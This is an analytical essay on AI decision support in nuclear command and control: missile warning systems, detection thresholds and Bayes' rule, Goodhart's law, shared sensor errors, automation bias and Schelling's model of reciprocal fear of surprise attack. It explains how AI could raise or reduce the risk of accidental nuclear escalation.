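# AI Decision Support in Nuclear Command: Deterrence Gains and the Risk of Accidental Escalation

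## How nuclear warning and command work, and where AI enters

A nuclear-armed state must be able to detect an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its forces. The sensors, communication links, procedures and people that do this make up its nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Computers have handled parts of the job since the late 1950s. Armed forces now also want AI decision support, which uses machine learning to detect threats, combine and interpret data, or recommend actions, while a person keeps the formal decision. They hope to spot attacks sooner, sort more data and make retaliation more certain. But in a crisis, the same software could help start a nuclear war that no government chose.

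Nuclear strategy rests on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable losses from retaliation. That expectation weakens if an enemy thinks a first strike could kill the leaders or cut communication links before any order goes out. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) explains that for this reason many officials call NC3 the "fourth leg" of the American nuclear triad, beside land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

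### From a launch to the president

The American system is the best documented. Infrared sensors in high orbit detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile, whose engines burn for only the first few minutes of flight. The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), a group of satellites that the United States began deploying in 2011, does most of this detection. Its predecessors, the Defense Support Program satellites, first flew in 1970. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 as it prepared to field a new generation. Crews at ground stations check the satellite data and pass on anything that looks like a launch.

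Once the engines stop, the bright signal disappears. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain can pick up the missile when it climbs above their horizon. Another radar, at Clear, Alaska, began missile warning service in December 2025, according to the U.S. Space Force.

The two streams of data feed into Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, a system for establishing whether an attack on North America or US allies is really happening. It relies on what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "dual phenomenology", a rule that evidence should come from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. Sunlight glinting off a cloud may cause a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it should not show up on radar.

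The assessment then goes to the president and military leaders. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon supports them, as does the Omaha headquarters of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces. If the president orders a strike, a coded Emergency Action Message goes out to missile silos, submarines and bombers. Airborne command posts can take over if the fixed ones are destroyed. The system has about 250 components, many of them decades old. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that maintaining and modernising it will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

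All of this has to happen within a missile's flight time. Bombers took hours to arrive, but the first Soviet intercontinental missile, in 1957, could reach the continental United States in under thirty minutes, and a missile fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could have destroyed the White House within six or eight minutes, and that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar scope.

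Decision time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment at which an order can be sent and carried out before the warheads land. Suppose that detection, confirmation and assessment take ten minutes, and that sending and carrying out the order takes another five. A thirty-minute flight then leaves the president fifteen minutes to decide, and a fifteen-minute flight leaves none. Time is shortest for a state that plans to launch on warning, before any warhead has exploded. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that leaders may have days or weeks in other circumstances.

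Russia, like the United States, runs a vast command network with Cold War origins. China's network is simpler and has less old hardware to work around, which makes new technology easier to install, according to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025). India and Pakistan leave decisions to collective bodies. Their command hubs are close to the political centre, so a single strike or failure could do more damage.

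### Always and never

The central difficulty of nuclear command is usually called the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Weapons must always work when the legitimate authority orders their use, and must never go off otherwise, whether through accident, theft or disobedience. Measures that serve one requirement often damage the other.

A coded lock on a warhead stops a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal crew if the person who would send the code is dead. Letting field commanders launch on their own authority if they lose contact with Washington makes retaliation more certain, but it increases the number of people who could launch wrongly. In 1961 the United States developed a rocket, almost entirely for the "always" side, that would broadcast launch orders by radio if leaders could no longer send them by other means. Dual phenomenology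 mainly serves the opposite aim, since waiting for a radar to confirm what a satellite has reported guards against a false warning but uses up minutes that a state may want for retaliation.

The same dilemma applies to AI decision support. Software that discards false missile tracks helps prevent a mistaken launch, but if it also discards a real one, it could delay or prevent retaliation.

### Three ways to an unintended nuclear war

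*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, a study for the US State Department (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), lists accidental, inadvertent and unauthorised escalation as the dangers analysts usually discuss. Each requires a different remedy.

Accidental escalation comes from a technical fault, a false warning or a misreading, and leaders with accurate information would not have ordered it. The standard example is a president who retaliates against an attack that exists only in a computer. Inadvertent escalation can happen without a malfunction, when one side takes a deliberate step in a conventional war, such as bombing a radar, and the other side responds as though the step was meant to threaten its nuclear forces. Unauthorised use is a launch by someone without the authority to launch. McDonnell and colleagues add a fourth danger, a botched attempt to use nuclear weapons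 under extreme conditions, which they think a government would want to avoid just as much.

Better sensors may help prevent accidental escalation, but they do little about inadvertent escalation, which has more to do with nuclear and conventional forces sharing equipment. Specialists call this sharing entanglement. The satellites that would warn Washington of a nuclear attack also detect short-range missiles in regional wars, so an enemy who blinds them to win a regional battle also blinds the nuclear warning system. This is one reason to take seriously the assumption by McDonnell and colleagues that nuclear use would most likely grow out of a major conventional war.

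These dangers grow when crisis stability is low. A crisis is stable when neither side has a strong reason to strike first or act hastily. If each side believes its weapons will survive an attack, both can wait and check a doubtful warning.

### What AI does now and what remains a proposal

Early automation in nuclear command followed fixed rules that programmers wrote by hand. One of the first systems, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment of the late 1950s, correlated radar tracks of incoming bombers and directed fighters and missiles towards them. Washington and Moscow later automated parts of early warning, partly to give officials longer to think, and found the results prone to false alarms, as Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, recounts. Machine learning works differently, because the program derives its own rules from examples. In American warning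 and command its progress is uneven across tasks:

| Task | What the software would do | Public status of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Separate missile launches from noise in satellite data | In use for regional warning, according to the contractor |
| Fusion | Match data from satellites, radars and intelligence reports | In development |
| Reading intentions | Estimate from troop movements or supplies whether an attack is coming | Proposed for nuclear use |
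| Planning | Update target lists and assign forces to them | Proposed; older rule-based automation in use |
| Option lists | Suggest or rank responses for a leader | Proposed |

The evidence for detection comes from a ground system called FORGE, which processes data from warning satellites. Space Operations Command announced that new FORGE software entered operational use on 23 September 2025 with a squadron in Colorado that follows regional missile events. The announcement does not mention AI, but the technical adviser at SciTec, the contractor, credits "AI/ML throughout the stack" with making the system more sensitive, so that it detects more and stealthier threats (SciTec, 2025). A vendor has reasons to use the phrase loosely, and no public source describes what the learned components do. According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, the squadron responsible for round-the-clock national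 warning should have FORGE by early 2027.

A second detection project uses new software to classify tracks as real or false, based on dozens of features such as speed and altitude. A track is a series of sensor readings that a computer has joined into one moving object, and most tracks are not missiles. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel handle more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Operators routinely dismiss these false alarms, which are far less serious than the alarms that reach a president. In a trial on more than 100,000 tracks, the software removed 80 percent of the false ones without losing any real events.

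At the stated ratio, 6,500 events contain about five real ones. An 80 percent cut would save operators a lot of labour but still leave them around 1,300 false tracks a month, or roughly 240 for each real event. The perfect record on real events is harder to judge, because Sodders does not report how many of the tracks were real. If the sample had the everyday ratio of real to false tracks, about 83 were real. Detecting all 83 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. None of those cases came from a mass nuclear attack, since there has never been one.

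Northrop Grumman developed these algorithms and expected them to enter operational use in 2025, according to *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* (Reim). There appears to be no public confirmation that they did. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the software as a 2024 development project that would help "if successful".

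New money is going into fusion. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose AI tools for tracking missile and space threats. In its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* call, the unit asks for software that combines live video, satellite images, radar feeds and classified reports, and displays the result within five seconds of the data arriving, preferably two. Each alert should carry a confidence score and a record of where its data came from. The alerts may go to an analyst who must act on them, to a person who only supervises, or into an automated process.

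*Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) sets the call in the context of missile defence, where crews short of interceptors have seconds to decide what to shoot at. The call does not mention nuclear command, but some American radars serve both missile defence and nuclear warning, so such a tool could affect what a nuclear commander sees even if nobody has started a nuclear AI programme. It could also weaken the two-sensor rule, because if one model processes both the infrared and the radar data, a single error can affect both. Participants in the crisis exercises that Saltini describes asked for separate warning systems that do not all draw on the same AI data sources.

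For the remaining tasks, the record is mostly statements of interest. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command in 2025, called AI "central" to modernising NC3, including decision support. Saltini found interest in AI among all five long-established nuclear powers, across early warning, intelligence, decision support, targeting and communications. Her evidence is thinner for some countries than for others. Every Russian entry in her survey relies on the writings of outside experts, with no official source.

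Specialists disagree about how far AI has already entered NC3. Saltini and colleagues think it "highly likely" that the integration of advanced AI has begun, citing OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear laboratories. This is weak evidence, because those projects concern research and risk evaluation rather than command operations. Shanahan, writing shortly before the FORGE announcement, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he considered its arrival in neighbouring systems "all but certain". If SciTec's description is accurate, the distinction between NC3 and neighbouring systems was already becoming less clear, because missile warning is part of NC3.

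In the most recent and least alarming assessment, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, although efforts continue in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. This is consistent with the programmes above, in which AI is reaching nuclear warning mainly through sensor upgrades and tools bought for other purposes. People still make the final decision, under policies that Washington and Beijing have both affirmed.

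### The case for using it

Planned constellations in lower orbits will multiply the data from warning satellites, and the officer in charge of FORGE says the old ground system alone cannot process it. Without better software, analysts would have to ignore some of the data or read it too late.

Software can also check a warning faster than a person can. Agahi describes comparing the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, then checking the result against other sensors and intelligence. The same methods can monitor the sensors. A detector whose readings drift or repeat in an odd pattern may be failing, and finding the fault early would let operators discount its warnings before a crisis. Since equipment failures caused several past false alarms, this may be the least controversial use of AI. Jaganath Sankaran, whose proposal McDonnell and colleagues summarise,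 would go further and build a system that could indicate that no launch is taking place even when everyone around it fears an attack.

AI's most promising benefit is that it could give leaders more time to think by shortening detection, checking and the sending of orders. McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision time among the possible benefits of AI and compressed decision time among its risks. The same software can have both effects. If it saves five minutes in assessment, a president could use them to ask for a second opinion, but the gain disappears if the staff, the war plan or the adversary adjusts to the faster pace and the answer is due five minutes sooner.

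Detecting a launch is a narrower problem than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on politics and on what the other government is trying to do. Agahi doubts that software will have that context. Real nuclear crises are so rare that developers would have to train many systems on invented ones, and the quality of the training would depend on the scenario writers' imagination.

### Why the evidence is indirect

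Researchers can't measure AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war by counting wars, because no false alarm has ever led to a nuclear launch, with or without AI. Governments also keep secret most of the evidence of how close any false alarm came. Theory can show how a better sensor or a faster reply changes each side's incentives, but not by how much. Published doctrine and declassified incidents describe real forces, though mostly from before machine learning. Probability models estimate a yearly risk from such incidents, using assumptions that no one can test against an actual accidental war.

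Experiments can isolate the effect of a machine's advice on human judgment, but the volunteers know that no city is at stake. In simulated crises, language models stand in for leaders but may not choose as a cabinet would. Air defence and targeting systems have been used in real combat, which left records of fatal errors, but the rules and time limits were unlike those of nuclear command. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no existing model or simulation captures the whole of nuclear command in a real crisis.

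## Detection theory: what happens when a warning system is tuned to a score

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s to describe how a receiver picks a weak signal out of noise. It applies to any warning system, whether the detector is a radar crew or a neural network, and it has the advantage over other kinds of evidence that anyone can check the arithmetic. The theory cannot establish how much risk AI adds, but it shows several ways software can score better while its alarms become less trustworthy or more dangerous.

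### Two curves and a threshold

A warning sensor measures heat or radar echoes, and a computer converts the measurements into a score for how closely an event resembles an attack. Solar glare, an aurora or a jet's afterburner usually gets a low score, and a missile usually gets a high one. On a graph, the scores for harmless events form one hump and those for attacks form another, further to the right. The humps overlap because some harmless events look like missiles and some missiles are faint.

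Somebody therefore has to choose a detection threshold, the score above which the system reports an attack. Attacks that score below it are misses, and harmless events that score above it are false alarms. Lowering the threshold gives fewer misses but more false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. The only way to reduce both is to push the humps further apart with better sensors or software, which machine learning may be able to do.

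People who work on warning systems have long known that near-certain detection and a very small chance of false warning work against each other. Turner (1969) treated this as common knowledge in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators who investigated a run of false alerts, called the balance between missed launches and irrelevant detections "a continuing problem" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. According to Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that may now be out of date describes the rate of "anomalous" reports as adjustable but impossible to reduce to zero.

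### How often an alarm is right

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set off an alarm. A president needs a different number, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Bayes' rule connects the two:

probability of attack, given an alarm = pD / [pD + (1 − p)F]

Here p is the prior probability, meaning how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate.

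The numbers that follow are illustrative, since no government publishes real ones. Suppose a warning system must judge 100 ambiguous events a year, which is about the right scale for the United States around 1980. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences that officers called to evaluate possible threats to North America in 1979 and 69 more in the first half of 1980, in addition to 3,703 routine conferences over those eighteen months. Suppose also that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events, and that in a serious crisis one ambiguous event in 1,000 is an attack. A million such events would include 1,000 attacks, which would set off 990 alarms, and 999,000 harmless events, which would set off 999, so about half the alarms would be false.

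Suppose raising the detection rate to 99.9 percent also raises the false-alarm rate to 1 percent. The score improves because the system misses a tenth as many attacks. But false alarms increase from one a decade to one a year, and only 9 percent of alarms in a crisis are correct.

If the humps are bell curves of equal width, moving the threshold of a single detector is enough to get from one setting to the other. The table also includes a better detector, whose humps are about 14 percent further apart, and shows two ways to use the improvement.

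| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms at 100 events a year | Alarms that are right in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 0.1% | One in 10 years | 50% |
| Original, lower threshold | 99.9% | 1% | One a year | 9% |
| Better, gain spent on detection | 99.9% | 0.1% | One in 10 years | 50% |
| Better, gain spent on fewer false alarms | 99% | 0.006% | One in about 170 years | 94% |

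The last two rows describe equally good software. If the designers use the whole improvement to catch more attacks, an alarm is no more credible than before, but if they use it to avoid false alarms, a leader can believe nearly every alarm in a crisis. A buyer who looked only at detection rates would rank the second and third rows equal and the fourth below both.

How often an alarm is correct depends as much on the prior as on the detector. A prior of one attack per 1,000 ambiguous events applies to a crisis. If it held all year, the country would face roughly a 10 percent annual chance of attack. On a quiet day the prior might be one in a million, and even the alarm in the last row would then be correct less than 2 percent of the time.

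### Where the threshold should go

A decision-maker who wants to keep expected losses as low as possible should report an attack when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the sensor readings are if an attack is under way than if it is not. The rule comes from comparing the expected loss from a false alarm, which is reporting an attack when there is none, with the expected loss from a miss, which is staying silent when there is one. Reporting has the lower expected loss when the odds of an attack exceed the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds, p / (1 − p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives the formula.

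If the prior probability of an attack were one in 1,000 and a false alarm were as bad as a miss, the readings would have to be 999 times as likely under an attack as without one to justify an alarm. If a false alarm were ten times as bad as a miss, they would have to be 9,990 times as likely.

The rule also works in reverse, to find how much worse than a false alarm a miss must be to justify a given threshold. With the bell curves and the crisis prior from the example, the original threshold makes sense if a miss is about 126 times as bad as a false alarm, while the lower one makes sense only if a miss is about 7,900 times as bad. An engineer who lowers the threshold to gain 0.9 percentage points of detection has accepted that second ratio, perhaps without noticing.

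Whether such a ratio is reasonable depends on the response the alarm triggers. Turner suggested grading warnings by that response. A low-level warning might put forces on alert, a middle one might send bombers into the air, and only the highest would lead to a launch on warning. Each level would have its own tolerable rate of false warnings. Sending crews to their aircraft unnecessarily does little harm, so a ratio in the thousands may be acceptable for that response.

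Launching missiles on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. An attack that the warning system misses would have come anyway, and the state loses the leaders, bombers and missiles that a warning might have saved. That is a terrible loss, but for a state whose submarines would survive to retaliate, it is hard to see how it could be thousands of times worse than starting the war by mistake. *Warning Systems and Defense Policy* (Paté-Cornell and Neu, 1985) includes launch policy in the calculation. For each of four policies, from launch on impact to launch on warning, its method gives the probability of an accidental strike and the probability of being unable to respond.

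Raising the chance of detection by the last few percentage points may also add little deterrence. Turner reasoned that an attacker willing to go ahead despite a 95 percent chance of detection would probably go ahead even if detection were certain.

American forces already apply different standards to data from the same satellites. For missile attacks on troops and allies in a region, commanders follow a doctrine called assured warning. Hayes explains that it favors a fast report over an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports, because short-range missiles leave little time to react. Strategic warning, which the president relies on for nuclear decisions, must be unambiguous. One control station in Colorado served both systems.

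This may matter for the new FORGE ground software, which went first to the squadron that follows regional missile events. If engineers tuned any learned components there and moved them unchanged to national warning, the threshold would still be one set for people who mainly need to take cover. There is no public evidence that they plan to do this, or any public account of how they would prevent it.

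### An analyst's decision in 1941

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, apply this reasoning to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. In their model, a US Navy analyst can alert her superiors now or wait for another signal. Waiting may spare them a needless alert, but an alert less than two days before a strike on Oahu, where Pearl Harbor lies, is too late to help.

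After a diplomatic breakdown and reports of Japanese task forces gathering, she starts with an 85.5 percent probability that Japan's aircraft carriers are heading for Manila Bay and a 9.5 percent probability that they are heading for Oahu. Every twelve hours she notes whether the carriers have used their radios, updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, projects the fleet's movements and compares the expected loss from an alert today with that from a later one.

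The navy last attributed a radio signal to the carriers on 26 November. Naval intelligence took the subsequent silence to mean that the carriers were still in home waters. In the model, the probability of silence is 0.8 in both home waters and the open ocean, but only 0.5 near the likely targets. Each silent half-day is therefore evidence against an imminent strike on nearby Manila, but not against a fleet still crossing the Pacific.

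The model recommends an alert for Oahu on 2 December, five days before the attack. The estimated probability of a strike there was too small to show up on the chart that day, and on 6 December it was still only 2.5 percent for the following week. The model recommends an alert at such low probabilities because Blum and Paté-Cornell set the loss from a surprise strike on Oahu at 1 and the loss from an alert at 0.00001, so an alert is justified once the probability of a strike reaches roughly one in 100,000.

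They acknowledge that they based these costs on their own sense of history, because the navy's records contain no such figures, and that the recommendation is very sensitive to the costs chosen. The model also cannot detect bad inputs. If the analyst wrongly thinks Manila is a much likelier target than Oahu, that mistake carries through to every later estimate.

The case supports acting on improbable warnings when the action has minor consequences, such as sending ships to sea. It does not support launching missiles on similar odds, because the consequences would be far more serious. The case also depends on Blum and Paté-Cornell's assumption that the attack will come sooner or later, so that no alert is "ever truly false in this model, only premature". This was reasonable in late 1941, when American leaders thought war with Japan was inevitable. It would be wrong for nuclear warning, because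 an attack between nuclear powers may never come and every alarm so far has been false.

### When leaders trust the detector more

The risk of a mistaken launch depends on how often false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to act on one. Suppose a detector raises one false alarm a year and leaders would launch on one in 10,000 of them. The annual risk is then one in 10,000. A new detector with ten times fewer false alarms would cut this to one in 100,000 if the leaders' behaviour stayed the same. But if its good record made them twenty times more likely to act on an alarm, the risk would be two in 10,000, double the original risk.

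Even a perfectly rational leader could produce a twentyfold increase. A president might retaliate only if she thought the chance of an attack was greater than one in three. In the worked example, she would never act on the first detector's alarms, which are right 9 percent of the time, but would always act on the second detector's, which are right half the time. She is better informed with the second detector, but she would launch on every false alarm it gave in a crisis. Real leaders have other evidence and other doubts, so their behaviour would change less abruptly.

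Psychological effects could work in either direction. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) cite research in which people are slow to trust a machine but, once they believe it works, defer to it despite evidence that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. They also cite experiments on algorithm aversion, in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes lost confidence in it faster than in a human forecaster. Researchers have measured both effects in other tasks, but no one has published a measurement for nuclear warnings, and the factor of twenty is hypothetical.

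Rare false alarms also give crews less practice at recognizing them. An officer who has dismissed several knows what one looks like, but if they came once every 170 years, probably nobody on duty would have seen one.

Governments can come to rely on a detector through policy as well. Turner listed launch on warning among the options a more credible warning system might open up. If a state adopted it, its war plans would rely more heavily on the detector, whatever any individual leader thought of the software.

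### Two sensors and shared errors

Hart and Goldwater called the two-sensor rule a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American warning system. If each sensor gives a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless events and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on one harmless event in a million. But the rule also misses more attacks, because two sensors that each detect 99 percent of attacks will both detect only about 98 percent.

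Now suppose that 1 percent of each sensor's false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors at once. These shared false alarms occur on ten events in a million. Both sensors also give false alarms by chance on almost one more, so the joint rate is about eleven times what it would be if all errors were independent. If a tenth of the false alarms share a cause, the joint rate is about 100 times the independent rate. Testing each sensor separately would not reveal the problem, since each would still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent.

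Two sensors of the same kind give weaker protection than two of different kinds. For regional warning, the 2011 instruction calls for stereo coverage, in which two infrared satellites observe the same missile from different angles. This helps to locate and identify the missile, but both satellites could report the same intense fire as a launch. A second kind of sensor is also not always available. The instruction rates radar coverage as green, the best grade, when radars cover at least 75 percent of the threat area, so even at that grade up to a quarter of the area may have no radar to check a satellite's report.

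Designers can keep the errors in AI fusion largely independent by training one model on infrared data and another on radar data, keeping the two apart, and multiplying their likelihood ratios in a simple final step. More integrated designs, such as a single model for both kinds of data, can introduce shared causes of error. Even two separate models can share a blind spot if designers train them on the same simulated attacks.

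Cueing is a subtler case. When a satellite reports a launch, software might point a radar toward it and accept weaker echoes from that direction. This helps find a real missile, but a matching radar detection is then partly a result of the satellite's report. Political intelligence can cause a similar problem. If the software raises its estimate for both sensors because there is a crisis, and the president then gives the alarm extra weight for the same reason, the crisis has been counted three times.

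These mistakes can be large. In the worked example, an alarm from one sensor is 990 times likelier during an attack than otherwise. Software that assumes independence would multiply the ratios for two such alarms and get about 980,000. With the crisis prior, it would display a 99.9 percent chance of attack. If the second alarm only repeated the first, the correct figure would still be about 50 percent. Blum and Paté-Cornell avoid this error by treating dependent sources as one, but that works only if somebody knows which sources are dependent.

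Fusion can also make one event look like several. When overlapping sensors detect the same event, software has to match their reports. Turner calculated that imperfect matching could raise the rate of false warnings by a considerable factor.

Direct access to sensor data is a partial remedy. During the false alerts of June 1980, command posts could see that the satellites and radars were detecting no missiles, and that missiles appeared only in data that had passed through NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command. If fused displays replaced the direct feeds, crews could no longer make that comparison.

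### What the score leaves out

Designers have no way to measure how well software prevents nuclear war, so they have to tune it to a proxy metric, such as detection rate or speed. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A high detection rate normally indicates a good warning system, because good sensors produce one. But when contractors compete on detection rate, or a training program adjusts millions of settings to increase it, they can raise it without better sensors, most easily by lowering the alarm threshold.

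No public document shows what any country's nuclear warning software is optimised for. The suggestion that it favours detection and speed is inferred from how American forces grade the systems around it. Strategic Command assessed regional warning by ten measures of effectiveness, which censors removed from the released instruction. Hayes gives examples of what the measures cover, and nearly all concern time, such as how quickly a report reaches its users and how much warning remains before impact. The instruction classifies a missed missile as a "mission failure". After a false report, the crew must send a cancellation and inform users on a conference call.

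Public test results have a similar emphasis. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote that the SBIRS satellites had accomplished their warning missions by detecting and reporting all missile events in real and simulated scenarios. After further tests in 2019, the office said publicly that the system had performed well, and it planned to put its full evaluation in a classified report.

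The scores for carrying out a launch order also favour the "always" side of nuclear command. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2020 instruction under which the armed services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything needed to carry it out. The instruction grades a radio link to the missile fields as fully satisfactory at 99 percent connectivity and unacceptable below 96 percent. These measures all start from a valid order, so they don't measure whether the warning behind it was true.

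However, the 2011 instruction requires strategic warning to be accurate and unambiguous as well as timely, and a secret score may well penalise false alarms heavily. The public evidence shows which measures a military organisation readily adopts, but it does not show that any nuclear warning software has a badly chosen threshold.

Goodhart's law is a particular problem when the test cases differ from the situation that matters. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that there are few real nuclear crises to learn from. Missile launches are common, but none has been part of a nuclear attack. American crews see between six and twenty on an uneventful shift, and armies have fired hundreds in a day in recent wars. Turner saw long before machine learning that analysts who forecast crises can build up a record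 in lesser conflicts, whereas engineers can give a missile-warning system only limited tests and must infer how it would perform in a real attack.

Engineers know the hump for harmless events from decades of observation, but they have to construct the hump for nuclear attacks from test launches, regional wars and simulations. A network trained on simulated raids may respond to quirks of the simulator, and a real attacker could use decoys, jamming or a trajectory that the simulation left out. The hump for harmless events may also shift in a crisis, because armies hold exercises, disperse their forces and jam each other's sensors. A false-alarm rate measured in peacetime could then underestimate the rate during the crisis.

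### Putting false alarms into the score

Designers can include false alarms in the score. Northrop Grumman's software for missile tracks had to remove false tracks without losing real ones, and it did both in its trial. A score that combines detections and false alarms addresses the crudest version of the problem, in which a contractor maximises detection and ignores everything else.

The designers still have to decide how much a false alarm counts. A natural choice is to average the detection rate and the share of harmless events that the system correctly ignores. The first two rows of the table then get the same score, 99.45 percent, although one setting produces ten times as many false alarms as the other. To choose between them, designers need the prior probability of attack and the relative harm of a missed attack and a false alarm. That probability can change from day to day in a crisis,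 and the harms depend on launch policy, which political leaders decide. A threshold fixed during development may be wrong by the time an alarm goes off.

Measuring such low rates is also slow. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, testers would need about 3,000 harmless but ambiguous events with no false alarms. At 100 events a year, that would take thirty years. Showing that the detection rate is above 99.9 percent would take about 3,000 attacks, all detected. Simulation can supply that many attacks, but the result is reliable only if they resemble real ones.

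A score for the software alone would also leave out shared errors and how people respond to alarms. Measuring these would require testing the sensors, software and crews together. Hayes recommends additions to the 2020 instruction that would move toward such testing, including false-positive and false-negative rates for AI, its performance against deliberate deception, the timing of human interaction with it, and failures that affect several systems at once. The instruction predates most current AI projects, and Strategic Command may have revised it since.

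Pressure to favour detection could remain even if the score counted every error. Su and colleagues warn that relying more on AI may increase both false alarms and misses, and that fear of missing a fast, stealthy strike encourages states to adopt AI more quickly and widely. A government with that fear would probably weight misses heavily, and software that followed its instructions perfectly would have a low threshold for raising an alarm.

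## Strategic theory: how one side's gain changes the other side's choices

How much a government fears missing an attack depends partly on what its rival can do. If the rival gets better at finding and destroying the government's missiles, the government would lose more in a surprise attack, so it has a reason to act on weaker evidence. The rival can work this out, which gives it a reason to become more nervous too. Detection theory takes the probability of an attack as given, while strategic theory explains it partly by the fact that each side may attack because it expects the other to.

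### When striking first looks better than waiting

The economist Thomas Schelling compared the problem to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether the same fear could lead two rational governments to attack. Schelling (1980) gives the full argument in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960.

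A simplified version needs three numbers. Striking first costs a government F, because the enemy will retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes and R if one does. If the government puts the probability that the other side is about to strike at q, the expected cost of waiting is q × R. Striking first looks better when

q > F / R

This is the rule for alarm thresholds in another form. Striking by mistake causes a loss of F, and waiting by mistake causes an extra loss of R − F. Schelling's condition compares the odds of an attack with the ratio of those two losses. It gives the same trigger if a first strike causes the same loss whether or not the enemy was about to attack.

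The numbers below are invented, but they show how technology on either side moves the trigger.

| Situation | F | R | Strike if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0.60 |
| The rival's AI makes one's missiles easier to find | 60 | 200 | 0.30 |
| Better protection for one's missiles | 60 | 70 | 0.86 |
| One's own AI finds more of the rival's missiles | 30 | 100 | 0.30 |
| Both sides can track each other's missiles | 30 | 200 | 0.15 |

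R doubles in the second row because an attack would now leave the victim unable to retaliate or bargain. F halves in the fourth row because fewer enemy missiles would survive to hit back. Between two countries with large, well-hidden forces, F would be almost as high as R, since a first strike would prevent very little damage. Each government would then have to be nearly certain of an attack before it gained anything by striking first.

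In the earlier worked example, an alarm during a crisis was right about half the time. If the same consequences applied to launching on warning, a leader with a trigger of 0.6 would wait after such an alarm, and one with a trigger of 0.3 would launch. The warning system is the same in both cases, so its false alarms have become dangerous only because the rival bought better tracking software.

### Each side's guess about the other

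Suppose country A buys that software, and B's trigger falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In a crisis, A disperses its own missiles as a precaution, and B raises its estimate that A will attack from 0.2 to 0.35. Under the old trigger B would have waited, and A could have waited too because it knew this. But 0.35 is above the new trigger, so B has a reason to strike. A's analysts can see this, which gives A a reason to strike first, even though it may have bought the software only to feel safer.

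Schelling asked whether such fears would compound gradually, with a small temptation on each side growing through rounds of "he thinks we think". In his model they do not. He gave each government a known chance of attacking when it should not, through accident or irrationality. Peace was worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. With these values, if each government's chance of a senseless attack is below 50 percent, two rational governments both hold back, and fear adds nothing to the original danger. If either chance is higher, fear leads both to attack at once.

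The gradual build-up appears when governments respond to danger by adjusting their warning systems. A government that feels more threatened accepts weaker evidence of an attack, which raises its chance of retaliating against a false alarm. This puts the other side in more danger, so it accepts weaker evidence too. Suppose each side starts with a 2 percent chance of attacking during a crisis and adds half of the chance it sees in its rival. Both end up at 4 percent. If each adds nine-tenths of the rival's chance, both end up at 20 percent. In general, each side's final chance is its starting chance divided by (1 − k), where k is the fraction each side adds. As k approaches 1, the final chance climbs towards certainty.

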